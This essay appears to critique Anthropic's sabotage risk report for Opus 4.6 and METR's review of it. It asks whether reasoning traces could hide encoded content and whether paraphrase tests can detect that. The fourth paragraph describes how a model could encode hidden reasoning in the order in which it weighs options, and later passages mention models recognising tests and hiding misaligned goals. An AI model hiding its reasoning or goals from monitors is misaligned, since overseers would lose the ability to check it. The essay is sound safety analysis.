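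The argument from math is fairly strong against codes that arise because they save space or improve accuracy. o3's odd vocabulary offers some support, since the model used it more in science questions than in tests of scheming. But a later Claude model, Mythos 5, wrote its least legible passages in a card puzzle, which is a counterexample to the idea that math will show the problem first. A long game or programming task may also require a model to keep track of far more than a math problem does, which would make abbreviations more useful.

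The argument from math is weak against codes that arise from a reason to hide something, because a geometry problem contains nothing to conceal. For these codes, Anthropic has to rely on its claims about training, which a footnote in the report qualifies. Early in training, Opus 4.6 learned from the traces of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and the first models in this chain had some incentive to minimize harmful content in their traces. Opus 4.6 could have inherited a habit of leaving such content out, even without direct pressure to do so.

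Anthropic overstates the test result in this report. It writes that Opus 4.6 does as well on math when a paraphrase replaces its reasoning, "demonstrating" that the model does not use the text in illegible ways in this subject. This suggests that the model read paraphrases of its own reasoning, but Anthropic trained copies of the base model on them. In the model's system card, Anthropic called it only "likely" that most of the information is readable. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better because the bound still allows hidden content to contribute several points, and leaked material from the benchmark, AIME 2025, could have raised both copies' scores.

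The conclusion about topics is also broader than the test supports. Suppose a model writes a trace about a harmless scheduling problem, and the order in which it considers the options encodes progress on a different task. The model could then reason step by step about that task without legibly discussing it, and no paraphrase test that preserves the order could detect this. Anthropic doesn't claim certainty, and there is no evidence that Opus 4.6 can do this. But the support for the conclusion comes from how hard such a code would be to learn, not from the similar math scores.

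METR also reviewed this report and again agreed that the overall risk was very low, but its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, based on a version from March 2026, is more critical of the individual arguments. Anthropic uses the paraphrase result as part of its case that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from its testers. METR rated its agreement with that claim as "Uncertain" and found that the evidence as a whole did not strongly support it, partly because the model might recognize tests and because Anthropic's assessment had missed examples of misbehavior.

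METR did agree with a separate claim that limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harmful actions very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards. The two ratings are consistent because a model can hide a goal without much reasoning but needs a great deal of it to carry out a complicated plan.

METR was more skeptical than Anthropic about similarity between models. It saw private information about the changes in scale and training from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and thought these changes might be too large for the older model's good behavior to provide strong assurance about the newer one. METR was discussing alignment rather than codes, but the same caution should apply to codes because they would also come from training.

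METR also criticized the limited evidence on how well Opus 4.6 can obscure its reasoning, noting that Anthropic had not used strong methods such as reinforcement learning or fine-tuning to elicit this ability. It recommended a deeper investigation of obscured misaligned reasoning. For codes, this would mean training a version of the model to hide useful reasoning in its traces and measuring how much it learns to hide.
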